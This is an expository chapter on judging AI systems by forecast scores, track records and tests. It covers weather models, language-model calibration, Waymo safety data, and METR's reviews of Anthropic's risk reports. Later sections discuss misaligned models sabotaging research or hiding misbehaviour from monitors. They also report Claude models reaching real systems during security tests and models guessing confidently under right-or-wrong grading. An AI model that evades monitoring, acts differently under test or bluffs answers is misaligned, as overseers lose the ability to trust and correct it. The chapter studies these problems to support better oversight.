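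The United States followed in December 2025, when the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the National Weather Service's parent agency, put three AI-based systems into operation. The basic one adapts Google DeepMind's GraphCast model. NOAA (2025) reported that this system needed 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based equivalent and predicted cyclone tracks better at long range, but predicted their strength less well. Another system pools 31 forecasts from a machine-learned ensemble with 31 from a physics-based one. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, found that the pool beat both of its parts for all major atmospheric variables, but its forecasts of hurricane strength also got worse.

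The agency had therefore published the weakness before anyone discovered it in a storm. In June 2026 it added public web pages with the new systems' scores. In July the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) announced changes to the basic model meant to improve its forecasts of cyclone strength and rain.

### The 2025 hurricane season

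The National Hurricane Center in Miami used AI-based models in its daily work for the first time in 2025. After each season it compares every forecast with the "best track", its considered judgment of where each storm was and how strong it was. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the average errors for the Atlantic in nautical miles, converted here to kilometres:

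| Average error in a storm's position (km) | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's cyclone model | 49 | 123 | 321 |
| Official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 |
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 70 | 190 | 323 |
| US physics-based global model | 85 | 238 | 671 |
| Baseline without skill | 164 | 544 | 794 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 |

The baseline uses only a storm's current motion and how past storms behaved, so it serves the same purpose as the almanac in rain forecasting. All the forecasters in the table predicted the same storms from the same starting times, so no model could improve its score by skipping the difficult ones. The comparison excludes the first two storms for every forecaster because DeepMind's model was not ready for them.

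At three days, the machine-learned model's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's. The official forecasters could see the model's output, which may have improved their own forecasts. But the 103 forecasts came from about a dozen storms, and a model that misjudges a storm will usually do so several times in a row, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Machine-learned models usually predict storm strength poorly, but DeepMind's model predicted it well. Its average error in wind speed two days ahead was 12.3 knots, compared with 13.1 for the official forecast and more than 20 for both global physics-based models. Its developers had trained it on cyclone records as well as general weather data. But when storms strengthened very quickly, which is when people on the coast most need a warning, the human forecasters did better than any of the models available to them.

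The live 2025 season also tested the developers' hindcasts. Google DeepMind (2025) had reported that for storms of 2023 and 2024 the model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's actual position than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In 2025 its five-day advantage over ECMWF's main physics-based model was about 90 km in the eastern Pacific and only 3 km in the Atlantic. The two comparisons use different ECMWF forecasts and the 2025 samples are small, so the hindcasts may not have been misleading. But a forecasting centre that had relied on them alone would have expected a larger advantage at five days than it got.

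One good season could also be luck, since the best of a dozen models in any year tends to have been lucky. A second season is a better test. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's model again had the smallest track errors of all publicly available models in the Atlantic and the Pacific through 6 September 2026, and it also beat the official forecasts.

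### Record-breaking heat

A model that learns from past weather might fail when the weather is unprecedented. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this with weather from 2018 and 2020 that broke local records for heat, cold or wind. Across all days, most of the machine-learned models predicted temperature better than ECMWF's physics-based model, but the physics-based model was better for record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The machine-learned models usually underestimated record heat, and by more when it exceeded the old record by more.

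Part of the reason is how their developers trained them. Suppose a town's record high is 38°C, and tomorrow has a one-in-four chance of reaching 40°C and will otherwise reach 34°C. A model trained to minimize squared error, if it must give one number, should forecast the average, 35.5°C, which is below the record even if the model has estimated the chances perfectly. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, so it will forecast 40°C about a quarter of the time.

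Biegert and colleagues, with Zhang among them, then counted hits and false alarms for 2022. The figures below restate their results for forecasts one to ten days ahead, for every 100 heat records that occurred:

| | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
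| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Judging the models only on the occasions when a record was broken favors the physics-based model, because that test ignores its 99 false alarms. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, and judging Finley only by the tornadoes that struck makes the same mistake. Biegert and colleagues used a score that also counts false alarms and weights them more heavily than misses. On that score, Aurora generally did best and the physics-based model did badly at longer ranges. After they corrected each model's tendency to forecast too many or too few extremes, the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information.

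Zhang's group knew about the dilemma. They also compared how many false alarms each model raised for a given share of records caught, and the physics-based model still did better. But in that comparison they checked each kind of model against its own reference data, so the records differed slightly between the two kinds.

Probabilities avoid much of the difficulty, because a model can give record heat a 25% chance without having to forecast it or rule it out. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles for 2022. Three days ahead, DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 had a 24% better Brier score for record heat than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with only 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

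This result depends on what counts as a record. Wessel and colleagues used two standard estimates of the year's weather. One had about 623,000 local heat records and the other about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. When they switched from the second estimate to the first, most of the machine-learned models' lead disappeared, and at some hours the physics-based ensemble was ahead. To resolve this, they used readings from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 was 10% better three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. The study covers only temperature in a single year, so it does not show how well the models would forecast a record storm.

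### Asking a language model how sure it is

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also put probabilities on their own answers, and researchers commonly obtain these in two ways. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can give it a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of each option. They can also ask it to write down how sure it is, as a percentage. The second method works with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage as text, and it may not match the model's internal probabilities.

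Either way, researchers can score the results like rain forecasts, with a correct answer in place of a wet day. Besides the Brier score, they often use the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and take the average gap between confidence and accuracy, counting larger groups more heavily. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *n* answers, with average confidence *p*ₖ and accuracy *a*ₖ, the error is

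Σ *n*ₖ|*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ|/*n*

A model that is 90% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.3. If it were 60% sure of every answer, the error would be zero, because the measure ignores whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also need to look at accuracy or a Brier score.

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported encouraging early results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. When models judged whether their own answers to open questions were true, their judgments were also informative, especially if they first saw several of their other attempts. But calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above", and models trained to predict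 which questions they could answer were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that training could also worsen a model's calibration. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to give answers that people find helpful. On part of a large multiple-choice exam, GPT-4's expected calibration error rose from 0.007 after the first stage to 0.074 after the second.

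Scoring rules may explain this. In the first stage, developers normally use the logarithmic score, which is proper, so the model scores best when it gives each continuation its true probability. In the second stage, the reward depends on whether people like the answer, and they may well prefer one that sounds certain. Weather forecasters felt a similar pressure when they adjusted their probabilities to suit the public.

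Asking a chatbot for a percentage can recover some of the calibration lost in the second stage. Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) found that several chatbots' written percentages were better calibrated than their internal probabilities. But Miao Xiong and colleagues found in the same year that the percentages mostly fell between 80 and 100%, usually in multiples of five, even when the answers were often wrong.

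Models are plainly overconfident on difficult questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions published in 2025, asked models for an answer and their confidence in it as a percentage. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7% right and had a calibration error of 89 percentage points, on a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. GPT-5, released that August, got about 25% right and had an error of about 50 points. The test exaggerates the problem because it includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed. Any forecaster would look overconfident if judged only on the days when the forecast was wrong. GPT-5 was not one of the models used to select the questions, so its error is harder to explain this way.

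### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that the way developers grade models encourages confident errors. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of scoring if it names a date, and none if it answers "I don't know". Developers who choose between models by such scores will therefore end up with models that guess.

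Kalai's group attributed some errors to the training text rather than to grading. A model cannot reliably learn facts that appear there only once and follow no pattern. The group calculated that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Grading helps explain why later training does not teach the model to decline such questions.

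Their remedy is to take off points for errors and tell the model the penalty in advance. Suppose a wrong answer costs *c* points, and the model believes it has a probability *p* of being right. By answering it can expect

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, it should always answer. With a penalty of one point it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, with three points 75%, and with nine points 90%. The hatchery that charged its sexers 35 cents an error was applying the same idea, at a much steeper rate.

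OpenAI illustrated the difference with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. From these figures one can work out their scores per 100 questions under different penalties:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Declining every question |
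|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

Under the usual grading, the model that was wrong three times as often scores higher. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it scores far lower than the other model, though a program that never answered would beat both. Neither model was told of a penalty, and both might have declined to answer more often if they had been.

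A penalty works as intended only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. A model that is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time will keep answering under a nine-point penalty and lose an average of three points a question. Graders also learn only whether the model's confidence was above a certain level. Scoring stated probabilities with a Brier score would give them more information, but Kalai's group thought it would lead to unnatural answers, such as a date of birth given with a confidence of 1 in 365.

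At least one widely used test now penalises errors. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis introduced a set of 6,000 factual questions on which each wrong answer cancels out a right one. Only three of the models in its first results scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, answered just over half the questions correctly. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. For its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, that share was about 50%. Such a large change within three months suggests that the tendency to guess depends heavily on training choices.

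### Forecasting world events

Factual questions test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, while questions about future elections, prices and wars test how well it can forecast. People have scored human forecasters on questions of the second kind for years. The best are called superforecasters, a name they earned through excellent results in earlier tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, started ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of forecasting ability, in 2024. It regularly collects new questions from prediction markets and from statistical series such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. Models give a probability for each, and the institute calculates Brier scores as the outcomes become known. Because not everyone answers the same questions, it adjusts the scores for difficulty, much as a weather forecaster's score needs adjusting in a desert,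 where dry days are easy to predict.

In the first round, superforecasters clearly beat every model. By October 2025, the models forecast better than the typical member of the public, but the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, still trailed the superforecasters, scoring 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better). The institute estimated that, at the current rate of improvement, models would match superforecasters around November 2026, and plausibly at any time from the end of 2025 to the beginning of 2028. The 2025 gap is therefore a poor guide to the present one. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest in summer 2025, a system built by the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants.

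It takes many questions to establish a score difference as small as 0.02. If two forecasters' scores on a single question typically differ by about 0.15 in either direction, their average difference over 225 questions still has a standard error of 0.01. Questions that depend on the same war or interest-rate decision add less information than the same number of independent questions. A model that can see the market's price may also do well on market questions by copying it. The useful comparison is then with the price itself, just as it was with the computer guidance for forecasters who could read it.

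ForecastBench uses questions whose answers are not yet known because hindcasts, which test a model on past events, are hard to do fairly with a language model. A weather model's developers know which years of data they trained it on, but a language model learns from a vast collection of text, and its developers may let in material from after their cutoff date during further training. If the training text includes the result of an election, asking the model to forecast that election tests its recall, however the question is worded.

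Restricting a test to events after the training data ends helps, but Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) described ways a model can still get the answers. A model that can search the web may find a page that someone has updated without changing its old date. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Suppose someone in 2026 tests a model on questions that already have answers, including whether a company will go bankrupt before 2030. The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be known until 2030. This is selective checking again, and a model could exploit it without knowing anything about the company.

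An open question has no answer yet, so none can leak from the training data or the web. But the examiner has to wait for answers, and by the time enough have arrived, the developers may have replaced the model.

### When outcomes come late or never

Scoring works for weather models because outcomes are known soon and there are many of them. ECMWF can check a forecast for tomorrow the day after, using readings from thousands of weather stations. Hurricane models are harder to judge this way, with only 59 five-day forecasts in an Atlantic season. Some ForecastBench questions are about values ten years ahead, so the first of those forecasts can't be scored until 2034.

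Much of the work that people now give to AI systems is harder to score than forecasts. A system may advise a government on where to build a reservoir, or a drug company on which line of research to drop. The result may take decades to appear, and nobody will see what the rejected option would have produced. If a system drafts a contract, a badly worded clause may come to light only if the parties fall out. If it reviews a program and misses a security flaw, the users learn of the mistake only when someone else finds the flaw, and an attacker who finds it may not tell them. The quality of an essay, like that of a wine, has no true answer to score against. Scores can also miss the risk of rare catastrophic failures, since a long run of good scores may contain none.

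When an outcome is far off, people can sometimes score forecasts of nearer ones instead. A drug company could ask the system how likely each trial due to finish this year is to succeed, and score those probabilities. But good calibration on one question may not carry over to a related one, and it did not for the St. Louis rain forecasters. A system that predicts this year's trials well might still predict poorly which drug will be worth having in 2040.

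## What a good record shows about rare failures and new versions

A record without a single failure still limits how often failures can be happening. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Yogo judged 100 chicks without an error, which puts the limit on his error rate at about 3%. To lower that limit to 0.003%, he would have needed to judge 100,000 chicks without an error.

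The rule works only if the trials resemble the cases that will come later, and if somebody would have noticed a failure.

### How far a car must drive without killing anyone

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American average at the time, and required 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

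A car could easily fail this test despite being much safer than a human driver:

| Car's true death rate | Chance of driving 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| same as human drivers | 5% |
| half | 22% |
| a fifth | 55% |
| a tenth | 74% |

If there were one death, the cars would need 435 million miles for the demonstration, and with two deaths they would need 578 million. A small improvement is harder still to prove. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, they would need about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that they were safer at all.

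Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe enough before they went on sale, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. A company can collect those miles much faster by carrying passengers, but then the public has to trust the cars before the record exists.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven about that far. Its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than comparable human drivers would have had.

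Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. If 841 is 82% of the expected number, that number is about 1,026, and Waymo's cars had about 185. Injuries are common enough to make the 82% figure fairly precise, since chance variation in a count of 185 leaves the reduction somewhere between 79% and 85%.

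But a low number of deaths over the same distance would prove little. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths, and cars no safer than people would have had one or none about 20% of the time. That national rate is also a rough guide, since it includes fast rural roads where Waymo doesn't operate.

Serious injuries fall in between. In June 2026 Waymo estimated that its cars had had 47 fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and Quartz (2026) gives the reduction as 94%. These figures imply about three such crashes instead of 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 82 to 99%, but even 82% would be a large improvement.

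Outsiders should check a company's analysis of its own safety. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and period. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction that Waymo reported. But the results for all crashes varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

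### The freeway suspension

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It told Sataua that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

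These failures are consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo's cars drove most of the miles behind it on city streets, where they still give more than half a million rides a week. The company had only begun offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, and construction closures are a small part of freeway driving.

A good average can hide a rare danger. Suppose, for illustration, that one mile in 10,000 passes through a freeway construction zone, and that Waymo's cars are 20 times as likely to injure someone there as elsewhere. In 270 million miles, they would have driven 27,000 miles through these zones and had an average of 0.4 injury crashes there. The record would probably not show the danger, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. Most chick-sexing examinations had the same weakness because they included none of the rarest types of male.

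The November incidents would not have appeared in crash statistics, because nobody crashed. The regulator acted on near misses, which happen more often than injuries and can therefore reveal a problem sooner. But it isn't obvious how many near misses correspond to one death, so they are better for finding a weakness than for estimating how much harm it causes.

The three cars that entered the closure at Burlingame were running the same software, so their errors should not be counted as three independent mistakes, as those of three human drivers would be. A weakness in one car is probably a weakness in the whole fleet, but one good correction can also fix every car.

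Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. After similar incidents in May 2026 led to an earlier restriction, the company made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. According to the department, Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones.

### When a new version replaces the expert

Software with a long record may have changed many times along the way, whereas a chick sexer with 20 years' practice is the same person who earned the record. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so they may differ from the ones that drove many of the recorded miles. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), similarly points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

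Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week in mid-2026. If it released a substantially new version every three months, each version would drive about 52 million miles before being replaced. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 197 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their overall rate, about 36. That difference is large enough to show within three months that a new version has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But even if the version killed nobody, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its death rate at 5.8 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Each version would therefore be replaced before its record could show that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers.

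The obvious remedy is to count some of the predecessor's miles. Suppose that an old version drove 200 million miles without a death, and its successor has driven 50 million:

| Share of the old version's miles counted | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| all | 1.2 |
| half | 2.0 |
| none | 6.0 |

The right row to use depends on how much the developers changed and whether the change affects the failure in question, which the mileage alone doesn't show. A new map of Phoenix is unlikely to alter how a car brakes for a child, but retraining the whole model might change almost any behaviour. Gemini's tendency to guess fell sharply within three months, and a successor could just as easily get worse at something nobody was checking.

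Developers can partly check whether the old version's record applies to the new one by running both on the same past cases, as weather centres do with hindcasts. If the two versions give nearly the same answers on a million old cases, the old record is better evidence about the new version. But old cases contain few of the rare situations that matter most. In a replayed drive, the other drivers also cannot react to what the new version does, a problem that weather hindcasts do not have.

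The developer's track record is also some evidence about a new version. A hatchery that hired an unfamiliar chick sexer from a good association relied on the quality of the sexers the association had sent before. But each version counts as only one trial, however many miles it drove. If a company has released ten versions and none had a serious hidden fault, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of such a fault in the next is below 26%, and even that assumes the next version resembles the others.

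### Planned changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has had to write rules for this problem. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Developers who want to retrain an AI system regularly could therefore have to submit repeated applications.

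In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise planned changes to a device together with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan". Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. A change outside the plan, such as using the device for a different disease, generally needs a new application.

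For example, a company whose software looks for broken wrists on X-rays might have a plan that allows it to retrain the software on images from new types of scanner, provided that each version finds at least as many fractures as the last on a test set that the developers have never used for training. The company would then be repeating a known-answer test for every version, which suits a device with a narrow purpose and clear true answers.

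Such a test is poor at detecting rare errors. If a new version makes no dangerous mistakes on 2,000 images, its rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 0.15%, or 15 in every 10,000 patients, by the rule of three. The company therefore also needs to watch what happens after release. It also has to state in its plan what will change, which is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, whose next version may be able to do things its developers did not foresee.

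AI developers have tried a somewhat similar approach to safety assessments. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that this assessment would also cover future models within a stated scope. Unlike a medical manufacturer, it did not need a regulator to accept that scope.

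### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A company that assesses catastrophic risk has no past catastrophes from which to estimate it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. One part assesses the risk from misaligned models, which act on goals their developers did not intend. A misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems could, for example, sabotage safety research or plant hidden flaws in software. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from very low in its previous report.

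Anthropic argued partly from its earlier models. It had trained them in similar ways and had found no severe misalignment running through all their behaviour, so it considered such misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This reasoning works only if the new models resemble the old ones and Anthropic would have noticed the problem in the old ones. The company acknowledges in the report that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

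Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

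A clean record shows only that nobody detected a failure. If monitoring catches a share *d* of failures, *n* trials with none detected put an upper bound of about 3/(*nd*) on the failure rate. For a million clean trials, that bound is 3 in a million if monitoring catches every failure, but 3 in 100,000 if it catches one in ten. If a model could hide its misbehaviour, *d* would be very small for the failures that matter most, and the model might also behave differently under test. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on its claim that its models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret.

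Even failures that nobody tried to hide can be hard to count. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had put them online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have got online. It had missed another set of such transcripts, and found a fourth incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

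Four incidents in 481 million would be about one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000. The smaller group gives a better idea of what the models might do when they have the opportunity, because they probably had none in most of the 481 million transcripts. Again, we can learn little from a low average about the unusual conditions in which failures happen.

An argument from limited ability avoids some of these problems. If a model cannot carry out a long, secret plan, it matters little for this risk whether it would try. Evaluators can test ability with difficult tasks that have known answers, as long as the model performs as well as it can. But the argument holds only until models become able to carry out such a plan. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of tasks that models could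 complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On METR's mostly software tasks, that length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have nearly doubled between the report's cut-off date in July and METR's review in October, and it would grow tenfold in a year.

An earlier review was similarly mixed. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's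 own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This record helped METR assess the claim, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

Anthropic has reasonable answers to some of the criticism. Its case draws on past models, but also on experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned and on tests of the new models themselves. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report, so they may have lacked evidence that the company had. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

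Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's, and that METR would publish its assessments. It also wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

METR had more access for its next review, which covered the August report's section on risks from automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

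## Testing AI systems with repeated and hidden questions

A new model has no track record to show customers or regulators, so its developer has to rely on tests. In one way, AI models are easier to test than people. They normally remember nothing from one conversation to the next, so an examiner can ask the same question a thousand times in an afternoon, and every repeat is blind. The doctors who read British miners' X-rays remembered the doubtful ones for months, and a wine judge can taste only a limited number of glasses in a day.

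A model's answers to the same question vary because it usually picks each piece of text partly at random. An examiner can often turn the randomness down so that the model gives nearly the same answer every time the wording is the same. This can make the model look more consistent than it is, because a slight rewording may still change the answer. Asking a question in several forms is therefore more informative than repeating it word for word.

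Repeating questions can also show which errors would go away with more attempts. Suppose a model gets one yes-or-no question right on 80% of tries and another on 30%. If a user asks each question nine times and takes the majority answer, that answer will be right 98% of the time for the first question but only 10% for the second. Average accuracy across the two questions barely changes, from 55% to 54%.

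Developers also repeat questions when nobody knows the true answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, describes interviews about the model's circumstances, including whether it is conscious. Another model conducted about 25 interviews on each of 41 questions, varying its manner and its follow-up questions. In some interviews it pushed for positive answers and in others for negative ones. Mythos 5.1 gave highly consistent answers, which changed little when the interviewer pushed. On average it rated its situation 4.4 out of 7, where 4 was neutral.

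The model often added that it might be answering positively only because of its training. A thousand interviews could not settle whether this was true, because the training would have influenced all of them in the same way. Blind repeats would have missed the State Fair panel's bias about Napa wines for the same reason.

### Contradictions where there is no true answer

A consistency check compares a system's answers to different but related questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for systems that may be better than any human examiner and for decisions that have no agreed true answer. The examiner needs only a rule that any set of correct answers must obey.

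Researchers found contradictions in all three areas they tested. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of two positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

Some of these rules are stronger than others. The rule about sports records is close to pure logic, while the bail example depends on the legal principle that a longer criminal record should not help a defendant. Even a weaker rule can be useful. The researchers who rejected a neural network for pneumonia patients could not read the rules it had learned, but they could have given it the same patient with and without asthma and checked whether the predicted risk fell, provided someone had thought to test for asthma.

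Probabilities have to obey exact rules. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of not winning. The two should add up to 100% but add up to 115%, so even someone who knows nothing about the election can tell that at least one is wrong and that the errors total at least 15 percentage points.

Taking 7.5 points off each probability removes the contradiction. It also improves the average Brier score of the two forecasts, whoever wins:

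| Stated chances of winning and not winning | Brier score if the candidate wins | Brier score if the candidate does not win |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | 0.231 | 0.281 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 0.226 | 0.276 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such contradictions by the profit a bettor could guarantee from them. In the simplest case, the system pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the candidate wins, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the candidate loses. A bettor who sells it both tickets collects $1.15 and pays out $1 whatever the result, for a profit of 15 cents.

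The paper uses a more realistic market, in which the price moves as the bettor trades, so the sure profit is smaller. If the system gives an event a probability *a* and its opposite a probability *b*, the profit in dollars works out at

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

A pair of forecasts fails the check if the profit is at least one cent:

| Stated chance of the event | Stated chance of its opposite | Total | Sure profit | Result |
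|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 115% | 2.3 cents | fails |
| 51.5% | 51.5% | 103% | 0.1 cents | passes |
| 1% | 96% | 97% | 1.0 cents | fails |

The last two pairs are both off by three percentage points, but only the last one fails. Its first figure puts the risk at 1% and its second implies 4%, a large difference to someone insuring against the event.

Human forecasters fail such checks too. Forecasters in St. Louis rated rain somewhere in an area as less likely than rain at one gauge inside it.

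A system can pass every check of this kind and still be useless. One that gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance never contradicts itself, and neither does the judge who gives every wine 85 points. Developers could also get a perfect result by asking only for an event's probability and subtracting it from 100% to get the probability of its opposite, but this would not make the forecasts more accurate. Consistency checks can prove that a system has made a mistake, but they usually cannot show which answer was wrong.

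### Easy questions asked again and again

When a question does have a true answer, an examiner can require a model to get it right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 questions that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

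Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from leading developers. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They scored 100% when one success was enough for a whole family of variants. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the one-success score and the consistency score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

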